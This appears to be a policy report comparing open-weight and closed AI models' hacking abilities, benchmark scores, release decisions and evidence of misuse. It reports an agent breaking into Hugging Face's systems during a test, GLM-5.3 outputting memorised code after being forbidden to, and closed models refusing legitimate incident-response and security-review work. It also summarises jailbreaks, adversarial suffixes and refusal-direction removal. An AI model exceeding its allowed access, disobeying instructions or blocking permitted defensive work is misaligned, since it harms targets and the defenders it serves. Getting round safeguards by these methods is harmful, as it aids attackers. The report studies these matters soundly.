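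When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it published the model's scores on both benchmarks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* compares these scores with those of two closed models. One of the closed models, Claude Mythos 5, is a version of Anthropic's Fable 5 that lacks the cybersecurity safeguards and that only vetted organisations can use.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
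| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% |

GLM-5.3 came first on CyberGym but was more than 20 points behind on ExploitBench. Triggering a crash is only the first stage of an attack, and V8's developers have hardened it against the later stages. The three models are within a point of each other on CyberGym, so that benchmark is no longer useful for ranking the leading models.

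A high CyberGym score does not prove that a model can find new flaws either, since the model is told roughly what to look for. Cornelißen notes that the benchmark's paper also describes a search for new flaws, in which models produced 759 crashes. People sorted through these by hand and found nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, or about one for every 84 crashes.

The difference between the benchmarks matters for dual-use policy because defenders can often begin a repair once they can reproduce a crash, whereas attackers need the later stages too. A model that was strong on CyberGym and weak on ExploitBench might therefore help defenders more than attackers. GLM-5.3's development suggests that such a model would be hard to make. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai set out to improve the model's ability to find flaws, but the model also more than doubled its predecessor's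 score at exploiting them, which the company had not intended. Z.ai had fine-tuned GLM-5.2 on a larger and more varied set of practice tasks, without changing the model's design.

### Estimating the open-closed gap

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that performed about as well and counting the months between the two release dates. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months. AISI's earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 put it at six to ten months.

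AISI used 70 of the 96 narrow tasks, choosing those that allowed comparison with older results. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On the range, AISI averaged the results of ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
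| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None; it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The headline lag of four to seven months is for GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two open-weight models. V4-Pro was further behind on the range, where it did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that had not been among the best at hacking. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

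CAISI reached a similar figure by another method. It estimates each model's general ability at hacking from its results on several benchmarks, using a formula that psychologists developed for school and intelligence tests:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When θ equals δ, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. A model 400 points better would therefore have about a 91% chance of solving a task that the weaker model solves half the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed GLM-5.2 level on this scale with Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

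The formula lets CAISI compare models that were given different tests, but it treats hacking as a single ability. The GLM-5.3 scores show that a model can be much better at one part of hacking than another. Closed models are also uneven. In the same assessment, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on a set of capture-the-flag challenges (70.5% to 65.6%) but lower on ExploitBench (40.7% to 57.2%).

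A model that is only a few months behind can also be much less capable. In June, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind, but it scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, well under half the score of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. That month, AISI had recorded some of its largest jumps in ability with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warned that its estimate could not predict how soon open-weight models would match them.

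### CAISI's findings on three models

Early reviewers disagreed about GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said that it rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at carrying out tasks with tools, at about half the cost. CAISI found it significantly weaker at hacking than either. The security firm Irregular also ranked it lower, near GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 but less reliable. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model often completed the first stages of a long attack but never finished one.

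CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with 30 requests that had an openly malicious purpose, such as help with sabotage. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added whichever of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around refusals) worked best. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, in which it spent up to 300 messages building working attacks. Those tasks did not mention a malicious purpose, and an attacker could also avoid mentioning one.

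In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI tested the model with its refusals intact, so all of these results are a lower bound on what an attacker could get.

In July CAISI and AISI also tested Kimi K3, and reported the results in *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They could run only a small selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Two details in the table come from press coverage: GLM-5.2's result for code execution (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*) and the American models' average score (ThreatCluster, *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*).

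| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model achieved arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of ten attempts. Until then, only four models had completed it, all of them closed. The best of those succeeded six or seven times in ten. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Moonshot then published the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported. Few people can run the model on their own machines because it has 2.8 trillion weights.

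CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The model scored about 9.8 out of 16 on ExploitBench, or 61%. Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government technology agency, published a separate test on 30 October. GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of the 41 flaws tested, while GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had not done so on any. These figures come from 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report on the test.

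Irregular saw a similar change on longer attacks. GLM-5.2 had completed none of Irregular's scenarios, but GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 at least once and refused none, according to Pogorelec. GLM-5.3 moved between several machines on a simulated network and repaired its own scripts when they failed. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) noted that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models.

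### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

In late September Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 was about as good at building attacks as Mythos Preview, which it had withheld from the public in April. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026). If both models had 410 independent attempts, their success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

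Fasano and colleagues also tried to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques, and succeeded in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards switched on. They concluded that the release had significantly increased the capabilities available to attackers, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these conclusions. It sells access to closed models, Z.ai gives away a competing product, and the main difference the study draws between them is safeguards that only a host can enforce. Anthropic also chose the techniques and tested its own product.

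The government tester CAISI and a competitor of Z.ai both put GLM-5.3 at about the same level of ability as Mythos Preview. CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57% on ExploitBench in July and later measured GLM-5.3 at 61%. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because CAISI let GLM-5.3 try each task three times and counted the best result.

The evidence on safeguards is less direct. CAISI found that the previous model, GLM-5.2, resisted public jailbreaks fairly well when a request was openly malicious, so refusals are not always weak in Z.ai's models. However, GLM-5.2 never refused to build an exploit in CAISI's tests, and GLM-5.3 never refused in Irregular's. These results are consistent with Anthropic's broader claim that the safeguards do little to stop an attack.

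Fasano and colleagues wrote that GLM-5.3, unlike other frontier models, lacked meaningful safeguards. The contrast is fair for the leading closed models but not for other open-weight ones, given how Kimi K3 behaved in July. The exact bypass rate also matters less for a model that people can download, since they can remove its refusals by fine-tuning it.

### One model, several scores

When Japan's AI Safety Institute first ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the model scored 0.61 out of 16. GLM-5.2, which it was expected to outperform, scored 2.80. The logs showed that GLM-5.3 never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so any attacks it wrote for those tasks did not count toward its score.

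The institute then changed three settings in the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. Two concerned whether the model could see its earlier reasoning, and the third explicitly switched on its reasoning mode. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34, above the 5.22 the institute had recorded for Claude Opus 4.8. Because the testers changed all three settings together, they could not say which mattered most.

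Other testers' scores, converted to percentages, show how far the setup can move the result.

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| CAISI | 21.4% | 61%, best of three attempts |
| Japan, original settings | 17.5% | 3.8% |
| Japan, corrected settings | 21.0% | 52.1% |

Z.ai does not seem to have exaggerated its score for GLM-5.3, which is two points above the corrected Japanese result and below CAISI's. The Japanese institute, an independent government tester, initially made a much larger error because its software did not suit the model. If it had published its first result, readers would have concluded that the most capable open-weight model then available was nearly harmless. The institute noticed the problem because reports of GLM-5.3's strength had already appeared, a warning that the first tester of a new model will not have.

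Counting the best of several attempts raises a score even when the model stays the same. If a model has probability p of succeeding in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 20% of the time has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. The 49% figure is relevant to an attacker who can practise in private, and the 20% figure to one whose failures would alert the victim.

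Extra time helps some models more than others. In one of Z.ai's own tests, reported by Baptista and Chen of Reuters, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-building tasks in two hours and 130 in six, a 24% increase. Mythos 5 went from 181 to 247, a 36% increase. The open-weight GLM-5.3 therefore looks closer to Mythos 5 in a two-hour comparison than in a six-hour one. AISI's ranking was less sensitive to the budget. When AISI raised the limit on its narrow tasks to 50 million tokens, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

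When CAISI and AISI tested ability, they used versions of the American models with the external filters turned off, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. The public cannot use those versions, so the published gap in ability between them and open-weight models understates how useful an open-weight model is to an attacker with no special access.

Memorisation is harder to correct for. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which made the planted change easier to spot. It kept doing this even after Irregular explicitly forbade it to output memorised code. ExploitBench may have a similar weakness, since its flaws are public and a model's training data may include descriptions of them. Irregular also saw closed models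 rely on memorised code, so memorisation can inflate their scores as well as those of open-weight models.

Testing models on unpublished flaws prevents them from relying on memory. dualuse's *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a test in which models tried to rediscover and exploit vulnerabilities that its author's team had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model, did better than Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders cannot check the result because the flaws are private, but it suggests that memory alone does not explain the scores of Chinese models. CAISI's private test of software engineering had the opposite result, with GLM-5.2 significantly behind Opus 4.6.

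### What the scores say about marginal risk

Whether GLM-5.3 added much risk depends on what attackers could use before. It is weaker than Mythos 5 and came out later, but most attackers cannot get Mythos 5. The best models they could download in early August were Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, and neither had achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 achieved it on seven of 41 flaws, which is a real increase. The Japanese institute estimated that running all 41 tasks cost only $679, or about $97 for each of the seven successes.

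Joshua Saxe made a similar argument about a weaker model in June, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He thought the most important fact was that criminals could run GLM-5.2 privately and use it at every stage of their work, from breaking in to spreading through a network. He also thought that most criminal groups were not held back by any one difficult task. If he is right, a test of the hardest exploits measures an ability that many attackers hardly need, and a cheap, moderately capable model could do more damage than a highly capable one with restricted access.

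The scores leave much of the marginal risk unmeasured. According to 日本時事新聞, the Japanese institute cautioned that it tested V8 without the barriers that separate it from the rest of a browser and computer, and that it used flaws for which patches already exist. An attack that works on this benchmark would fail against an up-to-date browser. The institute added that a low score does not show that a model lacks an ability, because attackers can give an open-weight model better tools and instructions than the testers did.

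### How much time withholding buys

The gap between open and closed models gives an estimate of how long a company can keep an ability from becoming widely available by not publishing it. For Mythos Preview, the gap was four to five months. Anthropic announced the model in April, and Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.3's weights about two weeks after announcing that model on 14 August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This is within AISI's estimate of four to seven months, although the institute doubted that its estimate would hold for so large a jump. The gap may be wider for long attacks. In Irregular's scenarios, GLM-5.3 made the kind of progress that Irregular had first seen from closed models with GPT-5.2, which was released about eight months earlier, in December 2025.

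These figures apply to a company with one of the strongest closed models. If a developer of open-weight models held back a release, it would delay an ability only until another developer published a similar model, which could take much less time. Z.ai, then Moonshot, then Z.ai again set new records for open-weight models on ExploitBench between June and August. But the last improvement was far larger than the one before it, so Moonshot's Kimi K3 would not have been an adequate substitute if Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.3's weights.

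A column in Lawfare argues that dangerous models can't be kept from bad actors, and that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as strong as Mythos 5. The measured gap supports the advice to prepare, but a lead of a few months can still be valuable. In the earlier illustrative example, where patching takes ten months, giving defenders first access gains $16 million if the lead lasts four months and $28 million if it lasts seven. The value of Mythos Preview's lead depends on how many of the vulnerabilities defenders found with it had a patch in place by the end of August, when GLM-5.3's weights were due.

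## What happened after open, delayed and restricted releases

A lead of a few months is valuable only if defenders use it. Since 2019, developers have delayed some models they considered dangerous, restricted others to chosen users and released others openly, so we can compare their fears with what followed. The comparison is rough because we can't see what would have happened if they had decided differently.

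### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI published only the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, because it feared people would use the model to produce fake text in large quantities. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million weights in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

During the pauses between releases, researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found news stories written by the different versions. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, so releasing the full model seemed to add little to what people could already download. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. When it published the full model, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

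The Brown University students had already published their replica in August. In October Max Weiss, a Harvard student, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write comments on a plan to change Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, in Idaho. He submitted 1,001 of them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of the comments, and then had them withdrawn. Volunteers who tried to tell his comments from human ones did no better than chance.

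GPT-2 could do roughly what OpenAI had feared, but no surge of fake text followed in 2019. That does not show whether the staged release worked. GPT-2 tended to become incoherent after a few paragraphs, and human writers were cheap, so propagandists had little reason to switch to it. Defenders could also do little during the delay except improve their detectors.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

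Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), it warned that similar abilities would soon spread and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. It gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it invited about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

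The partners found flaws quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. By July the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some of the partners. Both totals count flaws found, whether or not they have been fixed.

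More is known about repairs to open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) gives the results up to 22 May. Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 were real, but agreed with the severity rating for only 1,094. A copy of Anthropic's dashboard posted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026) shows that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 97 that Anthropic knew of.

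The later figures in this table come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which tracks Anthropic's public ledger of flaws.

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Recorded as fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 | 0.4% |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 | 0.8% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so the September row roughly shows what maintainers had done before attackers could download a similar model. By these figures, they had fixed fewer than 1% of the possible flaws Anthropic had found.

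The true share of flaws fixed is probably higher. VulnCheck tracked 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger lists as fixed, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. The totals also include false alarms and more than 1,600 duplicates.

Even so, there is a delay between finding a flaw and fixing it. Before a maintainer hears about a flaw, someone has to reproduce it, reassess its severity, check that no fix exists and write a report. Maintainers then took two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw, and several asked Anthropic to slow down. Some reports were of little use. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Companies that repaired their own code were much faster. Anthropic's business customers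 used Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws it tracked, and concluded that the danger did not match Anthropic's warnings. However, the number would also be low if defenders had repaired most of the flaws before attackers noticed them. The security specialist Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, since they would help attackers, but without them outsiders cannot tell how much safer the partners' software has become.

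In October Anthropic gave more defenders access to its strongest models, at three levels described in its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Defense Access covers work such as investigating an intrusion, and Red Team Access adds authorised attempts to break into systems. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards, and existing Glasswing members move to it. The Hacker News reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 50 security tasks with different levels of access. The safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access, where the model completed 34.

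### The June 2026 access order

The US government briefly imposed a much stricter limit on two of Anthropic's models. On 12 June it ordered the company to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to the company statement that Willison (2026) quotes. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. A senior official later blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

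GLM-5.2 appeared the next day. Sources differ on its release date because Z.ai released it to subscribers of its coding service on Saturday 13 June and to everyone on 16 June. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, AI researcher and newsletter writer Nathan Lambert (2026) found the weekend launch unusual and thought Z.ai wanted to benefit from the hostility towards Anthropic.

Some observers concluded from the new model that restricting access was futile. Uren (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand seemed to have stopped believing that dangerous hacking abilities could be limited to trustworthy users. But the model's timing proves little, because Z.ai must have trained it before the order. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as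 Claude Opus 4.6, an older and weaker model than Fable 5. Foreign customers who lost access to Fable 5 may have found GLM-5.2 good enough for ordinary programming, but it did not give attackers an equivalent of Mythos 5.

The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it remained unclear what the company had changed. Without knowing what the government was worried about, outsiders cannot judge whether 18 days offline prevented any harm. Every customer, including the vetted organisations that used Mythos 5 for defence, did lose access to both models.

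### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Z.ai chose to delay releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3. It warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and said it would use the two weeks between announcement and publication to test and strengthen the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights.

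Z.ai described three safeguards: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to refuse. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive security functions for verified users. Only the trained refusals would be released with the weights, and the company acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release, Axios reported.

Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders, especially small security teams and open-source developers who could not get Mythos 5. It said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws in software including the Linux kernel, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity. It also offered open-source maintainers scans of their projects.

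The two-week delay gave Z.ai time to test its own safeguards, but it was far too short for defenders to repair software on a large scale. Maintainers took about two weeks, on average, to patch a single serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found.

### Lambert's argument that little harm followed

Lambert's essay "The cyber risk discourse is broken" appeared on 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. According to Blanco, nobody had by then publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert reasoned that little had visibly changed since GLM-5.3's release, although the model was about as capable as Mythos Preview. He argued that the world would therefore have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. He thought there would have been more security incidents, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden change.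 He also thought that opponents of open weights had made the falsifiable prediction that current open-weight models would cripple digital infrastructure.

His conclusion about April does not follow directly from what happened in September. By the time GLM-5.3's weights were public, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for nearly five months. Mozilla had fixed its 271 flaws, and large software companies were issuing patches faster than usual. Attackers with GLM-5.3 therefore faced better defences than they would have in April. This objection is weaker for open-source software, where maintainers had recorded few fixes and serious harm had still not appeared.

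Later in October, developers announced a series of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, including PHP, the programming language behind most websites, and GitLab, a service for storing and managing code. Some people called the month "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it and no longer sure "fine" was the right word. He now expected an expensive period in which the whole industry would have to change how it maintains software.

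Lambert had also reread the warnings from April. He thought the podcast host Rob Wiblin had exaggerated in saying it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got Mythos Preview. He found the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of chaos more reasonable, though he thought the chaos had so far affected only companies that run large digital products.

The October announcements give little information about open-weight models in particular. The Next Web reported that month that researchers had found the PHP flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. SC Media UK reported on 26 October that attacks on PHP had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but that nobody had reported mass exploitation. Discoveries by defenders can raise the number of announced flaws without any increase in attacks.

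Lambert also discusses an experiment in which Epoch AI, a research organisation, used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from a Firefox user who merely visited it. This is evidence of what the model can do, but not of harm, since a criminal would still have to lure victims to such a site.

### Why attacks are hard to trace to a model

Everyone would notice if hospitals or power grids failed across a country, whichever model the attackers had used. The lack of such a disaster is therefore good evidence against the worst predictions. It is much weaker evidence about smaller attacks, because investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used a model, or which one.

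The victim of an attack by an AI agent may not be able to tell which model the agent used, even with detailed records. In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. The company recorded more than 17,000 of the agent's actions, but wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it still did not know whether the agent used a hosted model or an open-weight one. OpenAI later disclosed that it had launched the attack by accident while testing its own agent, which ran on several closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one (Fortune, 2026). If a criminal had run a downloaded model privately, no company would have had records showing which model was used.

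The effect on the public record can be large. Suppose criminals have carried out N attacks with a particular model, and investigators have probability a of publicly tracing any one of them. If the attacks are independent, the chance that the public record contains no traced attack is:

(1 − a)^N

If investigators trace one attack in 20, there is a 36% chance that they would trace none of 20 attacks. If they trace half, the chance is about one in a million. The share of attacks using open-weight models that investigators trace is unknown, so a fair number of attacks could have happened even if none has been traced after two months.

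Misuse is easier to detect in closed models than in open-weight ones because the host can see the requests. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. A count of known incidents will therefore understate the risk of open-weight models relative to closed ones.

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware (software that locks up files until the victim pays) that used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The ransomware turned out to be a prototype from researchers at New York University.

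### Recorded misuse of open-weight models

The clearest evidence of serious harm concerns AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, studied a forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts assessed 11,108 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. Offenders favoured Stable Diffusion, an image model with public weights, because they could fine-tune it and run it unmonitored. The charity could connect this harm to open weights because users discussed their tools and posted the results, which hackers seldom do.

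The evidence on fraud is less certain. In 2023 a seller on criminal forums advertised WormGPT, a chatbot that would write deceptive emails without refusing. He had reportedly built it on the open-weight model GPT-J. The advertisements are evidence of demand, but they do not show how many people its users deceived.

There is even less evidence about hacking. Jason Baker, a consultant at GuidePoint Security, told Axios that soon after GLM-5.2 was released, users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could bypass its refusals. He also said that much of the AI-generated attack software he knew of was not very good, and that criminals still lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale. If he is right, some of the harm from a release may appear only after attackers have had time to learn.

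In August, researchers at the security company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is a program that directs a model and connects it to tools. Because an open-source agent can direct a closed model, the attack may not be an example of harm from public weights.

*Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026, United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research) describes growing risks as open-source AI spreads among malicious non-state groups, and argues that policy has not kept up.

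### Defenders who turned to open models

After the July intrusion, Hugging Face needed to work out which of its systems and passwords the agent had reached. It first gave records of the intrusion to Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, Fortune reported. The models' safeguards blocked much of the work because the records contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. This also meant that it did not have to send the sensitive records to another company for that analysis.

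Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, saw this as a clear case of open models making cyber defence easier. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), he pointed out that a closed model had caused the incident and other closed models had then failed to help. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026) describes his own team's similar experience. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both refused to complete a security review of OpenWorker, a program the team had written, so the team used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

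Hugging Face concluded more narrowly that defenders should have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an emergency, and added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Hugging Face and Ng both have an interest in open models, since Hugging Face's business depends on sharing them and Ng promotes OpenWorker as an open product. But the refusals they describe are consistent with Anthropic's acknowledgment that its generally available models block most security work.

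Restricted access might have solved the problem too. Anthropic's Defense Access, introduced three months later, explicitly covers incident response. But a company would need approval before an attack began, and it would have to send its records to Anthropic. Downloaded weights require neither, although a small organisation may not have the hardware to run a model as large as GLM-5.2.

### Safety flaws found with public weights

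Researchers also use public weights to find flaws in the models themselves. Some of these findings have led to repairs, but the repairs have not reliably reached copies already in use.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) described a program that searched for strings of apparent nonsense which, when added to a harmful request, made a model comply. The search needs the model's weights because it calculates how small changes to the text will affect the answer. Many of the strings that worked on Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot, also worked on closed models. The strings succeeded in most tests on GPT-3.5 but in only about 2% of tests on Claude 2.

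The team told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. The companies that hosted closed models could block the known strings for all their users, but the program could produce new ones. Existing copies of Vicuna did not change. The following year some of the same researchers developed circuit breaking, one of the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues later defeated. They published protected versions of two open-weight models, but anyone could keep using the unprotected originals.

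*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) revealed a more basic weakness. In each of the 13 open-weight chatbots studied, refusals depended largely on a single pattern in the model's internal calculations. Suppressing that pattern stopped the model from refusing but left most of its other abilities intact. Developers and hobbyists both learned how fragile the safeguards were, and hobbyists soon uploaded many altered models that no longer refused. The paper helped safety researchers understand refusals better, but it offered no fix for the models already in circulation.

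Outsiders can sometimes repair an open-weight model without its developer. DeepSeek's R1 avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors. In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek published the weights, the American company Perplexity fine-tuned R1 to answer questions on about 300 of those subjects and published the result as R1 1776. If R1 had been closed, Perplexity could only have asked DeepSeek to make the change. People who wanted the corrected version still had to find it and replace their copy of R1.

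In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported another flaw in the original R1. It tested the downloaded weights because DeepSeek's own service adds controls that would have made the model's behavior hard to isolate. R1 normally wrote code with security vulnerabilities in 19% of tests, but this rose to 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike suspected an unintended effect of training. Perplexity had retrained R1 to answer political questions, not to write safer code, so its version may have had the same problem. Companies that had built R1 into products could review its code more carefully or switch models, but only if they heard about the finding.

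## Reviews of AI models compared with reviews of ciphers

CrowdStrike reported its finding about R1 two months after the model had gone through a more formal review. *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 on 17 September 2025, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* described R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review.

### What the referees of DeepSeek-R1 could check

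DeepSeek had posted an earlier version of the paper in January, and by September people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times. In response to reviewers' comments, DeepSeek added details about the model's safety and the kinds of data used in training, and toned down language that made the model sound human. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) still describes an "aha moment" in training, when the model began to write "wait" much more often.

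DeepSeek also had to answer news reports from January suggesting that researchers at OpenAI thought it had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. If it had, R1's success would be weaker evidence for DeepSeek's method, which rewarded correct answers without showing the model how to reach them. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* adds that R1's base model learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers that OpenAI's models had produced.

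DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so outsiders could not search it. Scientific American reported that Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure that R1 had learned nothing from OpenAI's examples. He thought other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work showed that the method was probably good enough without them. Those attempts are good evidence about the method, but they do not show whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's examples.

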